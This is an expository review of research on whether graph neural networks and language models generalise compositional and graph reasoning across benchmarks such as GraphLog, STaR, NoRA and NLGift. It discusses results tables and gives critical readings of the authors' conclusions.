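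Across the studies, the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on the training problems. It added little on short routes because supervised training could already teach them, and it could not start learning on distant chains because the model did no better than chance there. Both results fit the finding of Zhang, Neubig and Yue that reinforcement learning extends a model's range when training includes problems the model can solve some of the time.

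## From one set of relations to another: GraphLog, STaR and NoRA

A model given new relations can reuse only the procedure of combining them two at a time, unlike a model given a new map, which can still use the same definition of a shortest route. To test whether that procedure transfers, some of CLUTRR's creators built GraphLog, a second benchmark with many sets of rules.

### GraphLog: 57 worlds from 76 rules

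*Evaluating Logical Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2020) presents the GraphLog benchmark. GraphLog has 20 relations with no everyday meaning and 76 composition rules, such as "relation 3, then relation 8, gives relation 15". No two rules start from the same pair of relations, so the rules never contradict each other. Models receive the graph itself rather than text.

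A program shuffles the 76 rules into a list and slides a window of 20 rules along it, one rule at a time. World 0 gets rules 1 to 20, world 1 gets rules 2 to 21, and so on, which makes 76 − 20 + 1 = 57 worlds. Two worlds whose numbers differ by *d* share 20 − *d* rules, or none if *d* is 20 or more. The number of shared rules measures how close a training world is to a test world.

Each world has 5,000 training graphs and 1,000 test graphs. The model must name the relation between two nodes linked by a path of 2 to 10 hops, and the relation sequences on the test paths do not occur in training.

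The count measures how much two worlds have in common but not how difficult they are. Worlds 12 and 13 share 19 of their 20 rules, yet the network with the best average score got 77.1% on world 12 and 45.3% on world 13 when trained separately on each. One likely reason is that world 12 has 306 distinct sequences of relations, while world 13 has 149. Across the suite, Sinha and colleagues found that worlds with more distinct sequences were easier to learn, much as wider coverage helped on the maps.

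### Moving between worlds

Sinha and colleagues tested six graph neural networks, a family that includes the graph attention network from the CLUTRR experiments. Each network has one part that represents relations as lists of numbers and another that composes them. In four of the six, the first part computes these numbers from the large graph that a world's questions come from, so it can represent a new world's relations without further training.

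They first trained each network on eight worlds at once and tested it on three. They report that training on a mixture of similar and dissimilar worlds improved every network compared with training on similar worlds alone, but their numbers support this only weakly. The average gain was 1.6 points, while the scores have a spread of 7 to 11 points. The best network stayed at 53.4%, and one network lost 0.7 points.

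Accuracy rose as the number of training worlds grew from 10 to 20, then declined as more were added. Sinha and colleagues attribute the decline to limited capacity. But a table with 76 entries would hold the rules of all 57 worlds, so the networks probably did not store the rules in anything like that form.

In the transfer experiments, the networks trained on several worlds and were first tested on a new one without further training. This zero-shot accuracy was lower when the new world shared fewer rules with the training worlds. Even a perfect reasoner would probably do worse with fewer familiar rules, so this result is weak evidence about what the networks had learned. After further training on the new world until accuracy levelled off, the networks that had first trained on less similar worlds were more accurate. Sinha and colleagues conclude that diverse training makes a network better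 at adapting.

That conclusion compares one kind of source training with another. Source training looks less useful when compared with none. In a related experiment, the best network was trained on easy, medium or hard worlds and then on three held-out worlds, where it reached between 53.1% and 56.9%. The same network averaged 63.9% when trained from scratch on each of the three worlds that GraphLog reserves for testing. The other five networks also did better from scratch. If the held-out worlds were these three and the training was otherwise comparable, source training hurt performance.

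It may still have made learning faster at the start. Sinha and colleagues also measured accuracy after 5 to 30 steps of further training. On a world that shared no rules with the training worlds, the network with the lowest average score in single-world training learned fastest, so in-distribution accuracy was a poor guide to how quickly a network adapted.

When the networks learned worlds one after another, they quickly lost accuracy on the earlier ones, even though the worlds' rules never conflict. Forgetting decreased when the part of the network that represents relations was shared across worlds, but not when the part that composes them was shared. If the networks had learned a general procedure for composing relations, one would expect the composing part to be the reusable one.

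### STaR: paths that leave several answers open

In CLUTRR and GraphLog, a rule combines two relations into exactly one, but combining two spatial or temporal relations often leaves several possibilities. *Systematic Relational Reasoning with Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (Khalid and Schockaert, 2024) introduced a benchmark, later named STaR, based on two established systems of such relations. RCC-8 has eight relations between regions, such as "borders" and "partly overlaps". The interval algebra has 13 relations between periods of time, such as "ends when the other begins".

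Suppose a park borders a lake that lies inside a county, away from the county's edge. The park also partly overlaps a wood that borders the county from outside. How is the park related to the county?

- The path through the lake leaves three possibilities. The park partly overlaps the county, lies inside it and touches its edge, or lies inside it away from the edge.
- The path through the wood leaves five. The park is separate from the county, borders it, partly overlaps it, or contains it, either with or without a shared edge.
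- Only "partly overlaps" is on both lists, so it is the answer.

Neither path is enough alone. A solver has to keep a set of possible relations for each path and find the relations that the sets share. STaR varies the number and length of the paths. Its training problems have up to three paths of at most four hops, and its test paths are longer.

### Epistemic graph neural networks

Khalid and Schockaert designed the epistemic graph neural network, or EpiGNN, for such problems. For every node, it stores a probability for each relation the starting node could have to that node.

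1. The starting node is certain to be identical to itself. Every other node begins with equal probabilities for all relations.
2. For each link, the network composes what it knows about the near end with the link's own relation:

   φ(*f*, *r*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub> *r*<sub>j</sub> *a*<sub>ij</sub>

Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the starting node has relation *i* to the near end of the link, and *r*<sub>j</sub> is the probability that the link is of type *j*. The learned vector *a*<sub>ij</sub> gives the probabilities of the relations that can result from combining *i* and *j*.
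3. When several links reach the same node, the network takes either the smallest or the product of the probabilities for each relation, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

In the park example, the lake path could give a probability of 1/3 to each of its three relations, and the wood path 1/5 to each of its five. The minimum of the two probabilities is 1/5 for "partly overlaps" and 0 for every other relation, so "partly overlaps" has probability 1 after rescaling. Averaging would give it only 27% and spread the rest over six wrong relations.

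Khalid and Schockaert retrained the EpiGNN for each benchmark, so their results test whether the architecture transfers, not whether the learned weights do. It averaged 96% on the spatial half of STaR and 80% on the hardest problems there, which have three paths of nine hops. The version that multiplies probabilities did better on CLUTRR and GraphLog, while the one that takes the minimum did better on STaR.

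Architectures that had done well on CLUTRR did less well on GraphLog. The GraphLog results are averages over the five worlds that Khalid and Schockaert used, with a new model for each world.

| Architecture | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| R5, which learns explicit rules and applies them along one path | 75.0% |
| EpiGNN | 71.6% |
| Graph attention network that uses edge labels | 60.9% |
| Edge Transformer | 59.7% |
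| Conditional Theorem Prover | 54.5% |

The provers scored 95% on ten-hop CLUTRR chains, far above an ordinary graph attention network, but came last on GraphLog. GraphLog's rules have the same form as CLUTRR's, so the form of the rules alone can't explain the change in ranking. Khalid and Schockaert describe GraphLog as noisier than CLUTRR.

The provers and R5 largely failed on STaR, as expected of systems that rely on a single path. But some of their zeros reflect a time limit. Khalid and Schockaert recorded a zero for problems of five or more hops, where inference took more than 30 minutes. The Edge Transformer, which isn't restricted to single paths, did well on all but the hardest problems.

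### Language models on STaR

Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025), in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, gave language models the same problems. The prompt listed the graph's edges and the complete table of composition rules, with a number for each relation, so the models had to apply the rules but not discover them. When the models are not fine-tuned, this tests whether their existing skill at combining relations works on rules they receive only at test time.

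Ordinary language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters scored close to chance on all but the simplest problems. Chance is 12.5% on the spatial problems and 7.7% on the temporal ones. The table shows zero-shot results for two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

| Problem | o3-mini, spatial | o3-mini, temporal | Qwen 14B, spatial | Qwen 14B, temporal |
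|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path, nine hops | 90% | 78% | 20% | 14% |
| Two paths, five hops | 68% | 56% | 24% | 18% |
| Two paths, nine hops | 48% | 44% | 26% | 22% |
| Three paths, nine hops | 30% | 30% | 6% | 10% |

Each score comes from about 50 problems, so it could be off by as much as 14 points. The fall in o3-mini's accuracy is too large to be chance, and the extra facts don't fully account for it. In both halves of the benchmark, o3-mini scored 22 points lower on problems with two five-hop paths than on problems with one nine-hop path, even though both contain about the same number of relations.

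Khalid and colleagues also fine-tuned open models on small STaR problems, 57,600 spatial and 93,400 temporal. On problems with two nine-hop paths, the per-relation results for Qwen2.5-14B work out to 46% on the spatial half and 62% on the temporal. Its spatial score is close to o3-mini's 48%, but the two models got different problems right.

| Correct answer to the spatial problem | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | o3-mini |
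|---|---|---|
| "Equal" or one of the two "contains" relations | 36 of 36 | 4 of 12 |
| Any of the other five relations | 10 of 64 | 20 of 38 |

The fine-tuned model had learned a shortcut. If every link on a path is "equal" except at most one, that one relation is the answer, and the solver can ignore the other paths. The shortcut is valid on both long and short paths, but on the other five relations the model got only 16% right, barely better than guessing. Fine-tuned models also scored about the same with four paths as with two, although four should be harder for a model that works through them all. The reasoning models also used the shortcut when a path allowed it, but o3-mini's correct answers were spread over many more relations.

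The Qwen models' written reasoning suggests that their trouble began before they had to combine the possibilities. As the number of paths grew, the share they found fell rapidly. Following links is the skill most likely to transfer between CLUTRR and GraphQA, but here the models failed at it as soon as the graph branched.

These scores are a poor guide to current models. o3-mini dates from early 2025, and Khalid and colleagues ran the open models in a compressed form, which may have reduced their accuracy. The 90% score on single paths is still good evidence that one model could join relations two at a time using rules from a prompt. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the RCC-8 rules were published in the 1990s and o3-mini may have seen them in training.

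### NoRA: facts that lie off the path

Even in STaR, every fact a solver needs lies on some path between the two nodes in the question. Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *When No Paths Lead to Rome*, removed this restriction in a benchmark called NoRA. The following facts come from one of their examples.

- John is Mary's child.
- John lives in Rome.
- John and Eve are schoolmates.

Under NoRA's rules, anyone who has a schoolmate is underage, and underage children live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome. The path from Mary to Rome runs only through John, but the conclusion also depends on Eve. If we didn't know that Eve was John's schoolmate, he could be an adult who has left home, and we couldn't infer where Mary lives.

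NoRA has 284 rules about families, schools and homes. Training problems need at most two off-path facts, and problems in one test set need at least three. Das and colleagues left out R5 because it can't use off-path facts, and the Conditional Theorem Prover because it was too slow and can't handle NoRA's constraints. They retrained the other models, so this again tests architectures. The table gives results for stories without ambiguous facts. The Edge Transformer has two versions because some pairs of people have several relations at once.

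| Architecture | In distribution | Longer derivations | Three or more off-path facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Transformer, one relation per pair | 80.0% | 82.2% | 11.0% |
| Edge Transformer, several relations per pair | 80.0% | 49.4% | 7.7% |
| EpiGNN, multiplying | 53.9% | 71.6% | 4.5% |

The EpiGNN's low in-distribution accuracy suggests that its design doesn't suit these rules. The Edge Transformer learned the training distribution fairly well but failed on problems that needed more off-path facts.

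The scoring makes the failures look more complete than they are. A model has to name every relation that holds, so one that answers "aunt" but misses "maternal aunt" gets no credit. On a partial-credit measure that runs from 0 to 1, the three models in the table scored between 0.25 and 0.41 on the off-path problems.

The results on longer derivations overstate the models' ability, because randomly generated problems with long derivations tend to need few off-path facts. When Das and colleagues held two other kinds of difficulty fixed, the Edge Transformer with several relations per pair scored above 80% at four steps but only between about 20% and 60% at six. Shortcuts also helped the models with most of the ambiguous stories.

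Das and colleagues made a second version in which every test problem can be assembled from training problems, to rule out the possibility that the test requires something missing from the training problems. The models still struggled with off-path facts.

OpenAI's o3 had a similar weakness in 2025. With all the rules in its prompt, it was nearly perfect on problems that needed no off-path facts, but its accuracy dropped sharply on those that needed three, and it solved none of the seven-step ones. Unfamiliar rules are probably not the cause, since even the smaller o4-mini, shown only the conditions of each NoRA rule, worked out what followed for 96.1% of them.

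A third dataset, HetioNet, complicates the explanation for the EpiGNN's results. It has 55 rules about drugs, genes and diseases. For example, a drug can treat a disease only if it relieves the disease and has no side effects. On HetioNet's off-path problems, the EpiGNN that takes the minimum scored 77.2%, compared with 71.4% in distribution and 49.5% for the Edge Transformer. It can evidently use some facts off the path, so its poor results on NoRA must also depend on the particular rules. Das and colleagues suggest that taking the minimum happens to suit HetioNet.

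### Does a built-in procedure count as learned reasoning?

The EpiGNN's design includes most of what STaR requires, namely sets of possibilities and ways to compose and intersect them. Khalid and Schockaert measured how much this matters by removing parts of the design and retraining. The less constrained networks did not learn the procedure from the same training data. The full network averaged 99% on CLUTRR and 96% on spatial STaR. When its stored numbers no longer had to be probabilities, it averaged 36% and 38%. With a more general method of composing relations, it averaged 29% and 13%, and 13% is no better than guessing on STaR.

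Every architecture makes some assumptions, and the EpiGNN still has to learn the composition rules from answers alone. Its design is also useful for problems it was not made for. On eight tests of predicting missing links in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts), it scored best on two and was competitive on most of the others.

Still, like the Edge Transformer, the EpiGNN has its procedure built in and learns only the rules from training. Stronger assumptions leave a model less to learn but limit the range of problems it can solve. R5, which assumes that one path is enough, beat the EpiGNN on four of the five GraphLog worlds but can't solve STaR problems that need several paths.

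o3-mini's 90% on single spatial paths is better evidence of learned reasoning than the EpiGNN's higher scores, because nobody built the procedure into o3-mini and, as far as Khalid and colleagues know, it had not trained on these problems. The EpiGNN is still the better solver, scoring 80% on three paths of nine hops, where o3-mini scored 30%.

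## From four graph tasks to new tasks and logic questions

Like o3-mini, an ordinary language model has no built-in search procedure, so any skill it has at searching graphs is learned and might carry over to other problems. Shirai and colleagues at IBM came closest to testing this with questions like GraphQA's. They trained a small model on four graph tasks, then tested it on larger graphs, new graph tasks, logic puzzles and questions about real-world facts.

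### The training

The model, Phi-4-mini, has about 4 billion parameters and was trained on 3,000 examples of each task. Two tasks were counting the nodes in a graph and counting a node's neighbours. The other two asked whether one node can be reached from another. One of these used depth-first search, which follows a route as far as it goes and then backs up, and the other used breadth-first search, which checks every node one link away, then every node two links away, and so on. The graphs had 20 to 100 nodes and one-way links.

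Each training answer came with written steps. One published example is a graph in which node 0 leads to 1 and 2, node 1 leads to 3, node 2 leads to 1 and 4, and node 4 leads to 0. A breadth-first search for a route from node 2 to node 3 goes like this:

1. The queue of nodes to explore contains only 2.
2. Node 2 leads to 1 and 4, so these become the new queue.
3. Node 1 leads to 3, so the answer is yes.

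At every step, the search adds only new neighbours and skips nodes it has already visited.

Shirai and colleagues compared four training methods, all of which leave the model's original weights unchanged.

- LoRA adds small matrices to the model. For a weight matrix *W*, training learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and adds a multiple of their product to *W*. If *W* has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. With the inner dimension of 16 that Shirai and colleagues used, *B* and *A* would contain only 96,000 between them.
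- A soft prompt is a list of learned vectors, here 400, that the model reads before the question as if they were words. The list is the same for every question.
- Learned graph vectors differ from graph to graph. A separate network reads the graph and produces 400 vectors, which replace the written list of links. Perozzi, Fatemi and colleagues (2024), in *Let Your Graph Do the Talking*, introduced this method.
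- The last method gives the model both the graph vectors and the written list.

### Larger graphs and unfamiliar shapes

Every method scored above 95% on every task when tested on new graphs the same size as the training graphs, except for graph vectors alone, which scored 76.2% on counting neighbours. The next test used graphs with around 150 nodes.

| Method | Node count | Neighbour count | Depth-first | Breadth-first |
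|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, three solved examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 21.2% | 34.0% | 33.0% |
| LoRA | 75.8% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Soft prompt | 66.2% | 94.8% | 97.0% | 95.8% |
| Graph vectors | 0.4% | 15.8% | 25.4% | 27.0% |
| Graph vectors and text | 47.8% | 87.4% | 85.2% | 76.2% |

LoRA lost accuracy only on counting nodes, where the right answers were larger than any in training. The graph vectors probably failed partly because the last 100 of the network's 200 places for nodes never had any links during training.

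The written steps greatly improved transfer. In a separate comparison, LoRA models trained without steps scored 96% and 95% on the two searches in distribution, close to the 98% and 99% of models trained with steps. On graphs made of cycles, which need longer searches, the models without steps fell to 48% on both searches, about chance, while the models with steps stayed at 99%. Vompa and Tammet similarly found on SimpleLogic that learning to write proofs helped transfer more than cleaner data did.

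When the LoRA-tuned model wrote out its steps, its depth-first search still worked well on cycle graphs with 200 nodes, twice the training maximum. Its accuracy fell towards chance as the graphs grew to 280 nodes.

### New graph tasks

Shirai and colleagues then tested the trained models on four kinds of question they had not been trained on. They also trained each model further on 120 examples, 30 from each new task, and trained a from-scratch control on the same examples. These are the LoRA results.

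| | Edge existence | Shortest path | Edge count | Cycle check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 15% | 5% | 50% |
| Untrained, three solved examples in the prompt | 67.8% | 28.8% | 3.0% | 52.6% |
| Trained on the four tasks, no examples | 87.0% | 19.2% | 12.2% | 34.8% |
| Scratch control, 30 examples per task | 96.8% | 54.4% | 17.2% | 78.0% |
| Trained on the four tasks, 30 examples per task | 96.6% | 72.0% | 19.8% | 99.4% |

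The trained model did better on edge existence with no examples in its prompt than the untrained model did with three solved examples. This improvement is the easiest to explain, because checking for a link only requires reading one node's list of neighbours, which is part of every search.

Finding a shortest path also starts with a breadth-first search, but the model must then trace the route backwards and write it out as a list. None of the four training tasks required either step, which may be why the trained model did worse than the untrained one given three examples.

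In this experiment's cycle check, the model must decide whether a given node lies on a cycle, which requires finding a route from the node back to itself. In the small graph above, node 4 leads to 0, then to 2, then back to 4. The models scored below chance largely because they searched past the starting node without answering.

The training may have caused this. Its searches skip visited nodes, and the starting node is always visited first, so a model that follows this rule will ignore the link that completes the cycle. But that can't be the only problem. If about half the graphs contain a cycle, a model that missed every cycle but got all the other questions right would score about 50%, and LoRA scored 34.8%.

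Thirty examples per task fixed this almost completely, and the trained model scored well above the control. The most natural explanation is that the model could already search, a skill its zero-shot score barely reflected, and only had to learn when to stop.

After 30 examples, the trained model clearly led only on the two tasks that involve a search. Its 2.6-point lead on edge count could easily be due to chance, since it amounts to 13 questions if each test has 500, as seems likely from the scores.

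Without examples, the model that received both graph vectors and text got 39.8% on shortest paths, about twice LoRA's score, although LoRA led on all four tasks after 30 examples. In a later comparison of training methods, IBM researchers still found that models with specialised graph encoders generalise very poorly, but no method was clearly best on every kind of generalisation at any model size. *Lost in Serialization*, a study of how the written form of a graph affects language models, found that fine-tuning did not consistently improve performance on unseen tasks.

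### Logic questions as graph searches

A logic puzzle can have the same structure as a reachability question without mentioning a graph. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, introduced PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false questions about small hierarchies of concepts. Many of the concepts have invented names, so that a model can't answer from general knowledge. A short question of this kind could be:

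- Max is a yumpus. Every yumpus is a dumpus. Dumpuses are not sour. Numpuses are sour.
- True or false: Max is sour.

In graph form, Max leads to yumpus, yumpus to dumpus, and dumpus to "not sour". A search from Max reaches "not sour" but never "sour", so the statement is false. The sentence about numpuses is a distractor, which misleads a solver that only looks for the word "sour".

Saparov and He found that GPT-3 models usually took valid steps, but when several were available, they sometimes chose one that led away from the answer and never finished the proof. Breadth-first search avoids this problem because it tries every branch.

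Shirai and colleagues presented PrOntoQA questions in three forms: the original sentences, a graph the untrained model wrote from those sentences, and a graph the researchers put into the training format by hand.

| Model | Original sentences | Graph written by the model | Graph converted by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.2% | 54.6% | 47.0% |
| LoRA | – | 77.4% | 99.8% |
| Soft prompt | – | 58.0% | 60.8% |

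Converting the sentences by hand did not help the untrained model, which scored about as well as guessing. After LoRA training on the four graph tasks, the same model answered almost every question correctly. The search it had learned from meaningless graphs therefore worked on logic questions without further training, provided the questions were written in the format used in training.

The drop from 99.8% to 77.4% has at least two possible causes. The untrained model may have made mistakes in writing the graphs. It also used words such as "yumpus" as nodes, whereas the training graphs had numbered nodes and a separate list of their names. Testing LoRA on correct graphs with words as nodes would show how much of the drop comes from the change in notation.

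### Recognising a graph problem

To solve a PrOntoQA question by graph search, a model has to identify that the sentences describe a graph, write that graph down, and search it. Shirai and colleagues trained only the search. The untrained model could write graphs well enough to be useful, but they didn't test whether the trained model would identify the need for a search without being told. The researchers themselves decided to convert the sentences into graphs, and their published prompt for the model-written graphs also told the model to use breadth-first search. The table omits LoRA's accuracy on the original sentences, which would have been the most informative score on this point.

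Shirai and colleagues suggest training models to recognize when to treat a problem as a graph task, and perhaps leaving the search to a tool. An ordinary program can search a correct graph without error, just as a logic program could compose the relations that models extracted from CLUTRR stories. Building the graph from the text is harder. *Reasoning with Graphs* (2025) makes this a general first step, in which a language model turns its input into an explicit graph before reasoning about it.

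### Questions about real-world facts

Shirai and colleagues also used LC-QuAD 2.0, a set of questions answerable from Wikidata. They kept the yes-or-no questions and gave the model a small set of related facts for each. One question asks whether the wheelbase of the LuAZ-967, a Soviet amphibious vehicle, equals 1800. They presented the facts either as triples, such as (LuAZ-967, wheelbase, 1800), or in a format closer to the training graphs.

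| Model | Triples | Format close to training |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.7% | 50.7% |
| LoRA, trained on the four tasks | 62.5% | 62.1% |
| Scratch control, 30 examples | – | 70.3% |
| LoRA, trained on the four tasks, then 30 examples | – | 74.7% |

Without examples, the graph-trained model did worse than the untrained model at its best. After 30 examples, the graph-trained model scored 4.4 points higher than the control.

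Shirai and colleagues suspected that numbers in the questions confused the model, because its training had used numbers as node names. On the 156 questions without numerical values, in the format close to training, LoRA scored 64.1%, the untrained model 26.3%, and the random baseline 61.6%. They took LoRA's result as a sign of some generalisation, but it got only about four more questions right than the random baseline. Most of its lead over the untrained model came from that model's poor handling of the format.

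LC-QuAD is a harder target than PrOntoQA for several reasons. Some of its questions require comparing two values, and others, such as whether Pope Paul VI worked in both Rome and Munich, require two separate facts. Its links also have labels, unlike those in the training graphs.

The conversion may have added a problem. It merged each relation with its object, so "subclass of amphibious vehicle" became a single node. In the published example, this node has no link to the separate node for "amphibious vehicle", which leads to "watercraft". The triples show in two steps that the LuAZ-967 is a kind of watercraft, but a search of the converted graph stops after the first. The wheelbase question is unaffected because its answer is one link away.

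The trained search works for PrOntoQA because nearly all its links mean "is a", so reaching a node is enough to answer the question. In CLUTRR, the answer depends on the labels on the links, so the same training could at most help a model find the chain between two people.

### From GraphQA to school mathematics

Going from graph tasks to mathematics is an even bigger step. *GRAPHGEM*, a 2024 Stanford course project by Sun, fine-tuned Gemma-2B-it, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on questions generated with GraphQA's code. Sun made an "easy" set from GraphQA's six main tasks and a "hard" set from six others, including shortest path and triangle counting. Each set had 172,800 training questions. Some versions of the model trained on answers alone, and others also trained on explanations. Sun then tested each version on the set it had not seen and on GSM8K, a collection of school-level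 math word problems.

| Training | Easy graph tasks | Hard graph tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 28.2% | 10.0% |
| Easy, answers only | – | 16.0% | 24.1% |
| Easy, with explanations | – | 20.0% | 11.2% |
| Hard, answers only | 33.8% | – | 27.5% |
| Hard, with explanations | 40.0% | – | 18.4% |

The GSM8K score rose from 10.0% to 27.5%, a striking gain for a model that saw no word problems in this training, but the other results make it doubtful that graph reasoning was the cause. Explanations helped with unseen graph tasks, as one would expect if the model had learned something about graphs, but they reduced the gain in mathematics. Training on easy answers alone raised the GSM8K score by 14.1 points and lowered accuracy on the hard graph tasks by 12.2 points, which would be odd if the model were applying a graph skill to word problems.

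Some of the gain could come from a change in how the model presents its answers, as it did for the mathematics-trained models that Lyu examined. A control trained on an equal number of questions unrelated to graphs would have helped to test this, but Sun did not have one. The training answers were also unbalanced. In the cycle check, 91% of the answers were "yes", and the original Gemma scored exactly 91% by always answering "yes".

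*Improving LLMs' Generalized Reasoning Abilities by Graph Problems* (2025) takes the same idea much further, with continued pretraining on about 10.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) covering 23 graph tasks. The training data include program code as well as written solutions, so any improvement in reasoning could come from the code, the graphs or both.

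## Between graph algorithms, and from graphs to everyday questions: NLGift

Shirai and colleagues showed that a model that has learned to search graphs can answer logic questions once someone rewrites them as graphs. A year earlier, Zhang and colleagues had tested larger changes, from one graph algorithm to another and then from graphs to everyday questions that don't mention them. Their test suite, NLGift, was the first broad one of this kind. They fine-tuned two older models, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5.

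Most of NLGift's 37,000 problems are versions of four graph problems: connectivity, shortest path, maximum flow and topological sort. Topological sort means ordering the nodes so that every one-way link points forwards, like a to-do list in which some jobs must come before others. In most experiments, the models trained on 500 problems with solutions generated from fixed rules, then answered 500 problems of a different kind.

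### New wording, numbers and graphs

The table shows the number of pairs of training and test sets on which a model made a significant gain and reached a Performance Gap Recovered (PGR) of at least 0.8, the threshold for strong recovery.

| What changed | Pairs tested | Strong recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the graph | 48 | 10 |
| Range of the numbers | 24 | 12 |
| Size of the graph | 8 | 2 |
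| Type of graph | 16 | 10 |
| Graph problem | 24 | 0 |

Models showed strong recovery less often with new wording than with new numbers or new types of graph, although Zhang and colleagues had expected wording to be the easiest change. Gains were significant in 33 of the 48 wording pairs (21 for GPT-3.5 and 12 for Llama-2).

On connectivity, Llama-2's transfer seems to have depended on how the text named the nodes. After training on the adjacency encoding, which numbers the nodes, it scored 66.0% on the incident encoding, which also numbers them, but only about 52% on the friendship encoding and 51% on one that uses letters. Those last two scores were no better than before training. After training on friendships, it did well on letters (68.6%) but not on either numbered encoding. In one published example, Llama-2 trained on the incident encoding was told that Evan and Christian are friends.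 It answered that no path connects them, saying the link between them was a "negative edge".

Changing the type of numbers between training and testing hardly affected GPT-3.5's accuracy on shortest-path problems. The model scored between 58.0% and 63.8% for every pairing of training and test numbers, which were small whole numbers, large whole numbers or decimals. On maximum flow, it scored 26.2% on small numbers and 9.4% on large ones after training on small numbers. However, training on large numbers gave only 9.2% on large numbers, so there was little skill to transfer.

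Changing the size of the graphs usually affected transfer more than changing the random process that generated them or how often they contained triangles. Models trained on graphs of 3 to 10 nodes and tested on graphs of 11 to 25 recovered less than 60% of the possible gain in all four cases. Both strong recoveries came when models trained on large graphs were tested on small ones, on shortest-path problems.

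### From one graph problem to another

The next experiment changed the problem itself. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed from the untrained baseline, with Llama-2 first and GPT-3.5 second.

| Trained on | Connectivity | Topological sort | Shortest path | Maximum flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | +20.8 / +22.6 | −11.0 / +9.8 | +0.4 / +9.2 | +5.4 / +2.4 |
| Topological sort | −5.0 / +15.2 | +50.8 / +57.4 | −4.6 / −4.0 | −4.2 / +1.8 |
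| Shortest path | +13.6 / +6.6 | −5.4 / +5.8 | +32.6 / +20.0 | +7.0 / +1.2 |
| Maximum flow | +6.4 / +9.2 | −9.6 / +21.4 | −2.2 / −2.4 | +9.8 / +14.4 |

Both models improved on every problem they trained on. Of the 24 results on other problems, eight were significant gains and nine were losses. The highest PGR was 0.71.

Training Llama-2 on shortest paths improved its performance on connectivity, as in the earlier worked example, but training it on connectivity raised its shortest-path score by only 0.4 points. Finding a shortest path also shows that a path exists, which may partly explain this asymmetry. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 gained slightly more when transferring from connectivity to shortest paths than the other way around.

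In the topological-sort column, training on anything other than topological sort lowered Llama-2's score and raised GPT-3.5's. If transfer depended mainly on what two algorithms have in common, the results should depend more on the source problem and less on the model. Some of these changes may instead reflect how fine-tuning changed each model's way of answering.

To check whether GPT-3.5 had simply misunderstood the new problems, Zhang and colleagues put solved examples in its prompt. Transfer then looked weaker, with only one significant gain among the 12 results, compared with five without examples. This was partly because the examples also helped the untrained model on connectivity.

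### Questions that do not mention a graph

For everyday questions, the models trained on 1,000 graph problems, either from all four types or only from those that Zhang and colleagues considered related to the test. There were four tests:

- StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps of reasoning.
- Knowledge Crosswords has multiple-choice questions that combine several facts.
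- ExplaGraphs asks whether one argument supports or counters another.
- Proscript asks for the steps of an everyday plan in the right order, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk.

Two models, four tests and two training mixes gave 16 results, all of them GPT-3.5's scores. Graph training significantly improved the score in one (6%) and lowered it in 11 (69%).

| GPT-3.5's training | StrategyQA | Knowledge Crosswords | ExplaGraphs | Proscript |
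|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 56.6% | 84.5% | 54.9% |
| Related graph problems | 66.9% | 54.4% | 81.2% | 46.7% |
| All four graph problems | 67.8% | 50.6% | 77.4% | 48.5% |
| The test task itself | 78.4% | 82.5% | 94.6% | 87.2% |

Proscript looks like the best candidate for transfer because putting steps in order resembles topological sort, but it also requires facts that graph training doesn't teach. A topological-sort problem states which node must come before which, whereas Proscript gives only the goal and the steps. The model has to know, for example, that the fridge must be open before anyone can take out the milk. The other tests also leave out the graph, so a model could become much better at searching graphs without being able to use that skill on them.

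That would explain a lack of improvement, but not why scores fell.

### Attempted remedies

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve Llama-2's transfer in three ways. They added 200 examples of program code, either general or about graphs, to the training data. They replaced the rule-written solutions with correct ones written by GPT-3.5. They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of solutions to make the better one more likely, in this case the one with the correct answer.

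| Llama-2's training | StrategyQA | Knowledge Crosswords | ExplaGraphs | Proscript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.5% | 24.2% | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| With general code | 54.5% | 26.9% | 56.5% | 27.9% |
| With graph code | 53.9% | 19.0% | 66.0% | 27.9% |
| With GPT-3.5's solutions | 54.1% | 25.8% | 64.6% | 26.1% |
| With preference training | 55.9% | 25.9% | 56.6% | 48.9% |

Zhang and colleagues consider preference training the most promising because it came first on two of the four tests. But its small lead over ordinary fine-tuning on StrategyQA could be due to chance, and it reduced the model's accuracy to nearly zero when graph size changed. Code and GPT-3.5's solutions lowered the Proscript score by more than 17 points. Proscript gives credit only to answers that include every step, so some of that loss may come from missing steps rather than steps in the wrong order.

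### Memorised patterns or poor training?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are "mostly pattern regurgitators". The wording results support this, especially Llama-2's failures when only the node names and sentences changed. But NLGift's training had several other weaknesses that could have produced the same results.

The small number of training examples may be one reason for the weak transfer, since a model that has barely learned a skill has little to transfer. When GPT-3.5's 500 examples were a mixture of all four problems, its accuracy on maximum flow did not improve even with 125 examples of that problem. More data isn't enough on its own, however, since Sun's Gemma model got worse at harder graph questions after training on 172,800 easy ones.

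Training on a small dataset can also improve reasoning in other subjects. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After eight passes through 2,500 examples, its score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 44.1% to 59.9%. After one pass through about 20,000 examples, with the same number of updates, its score rose to only 46.8%.

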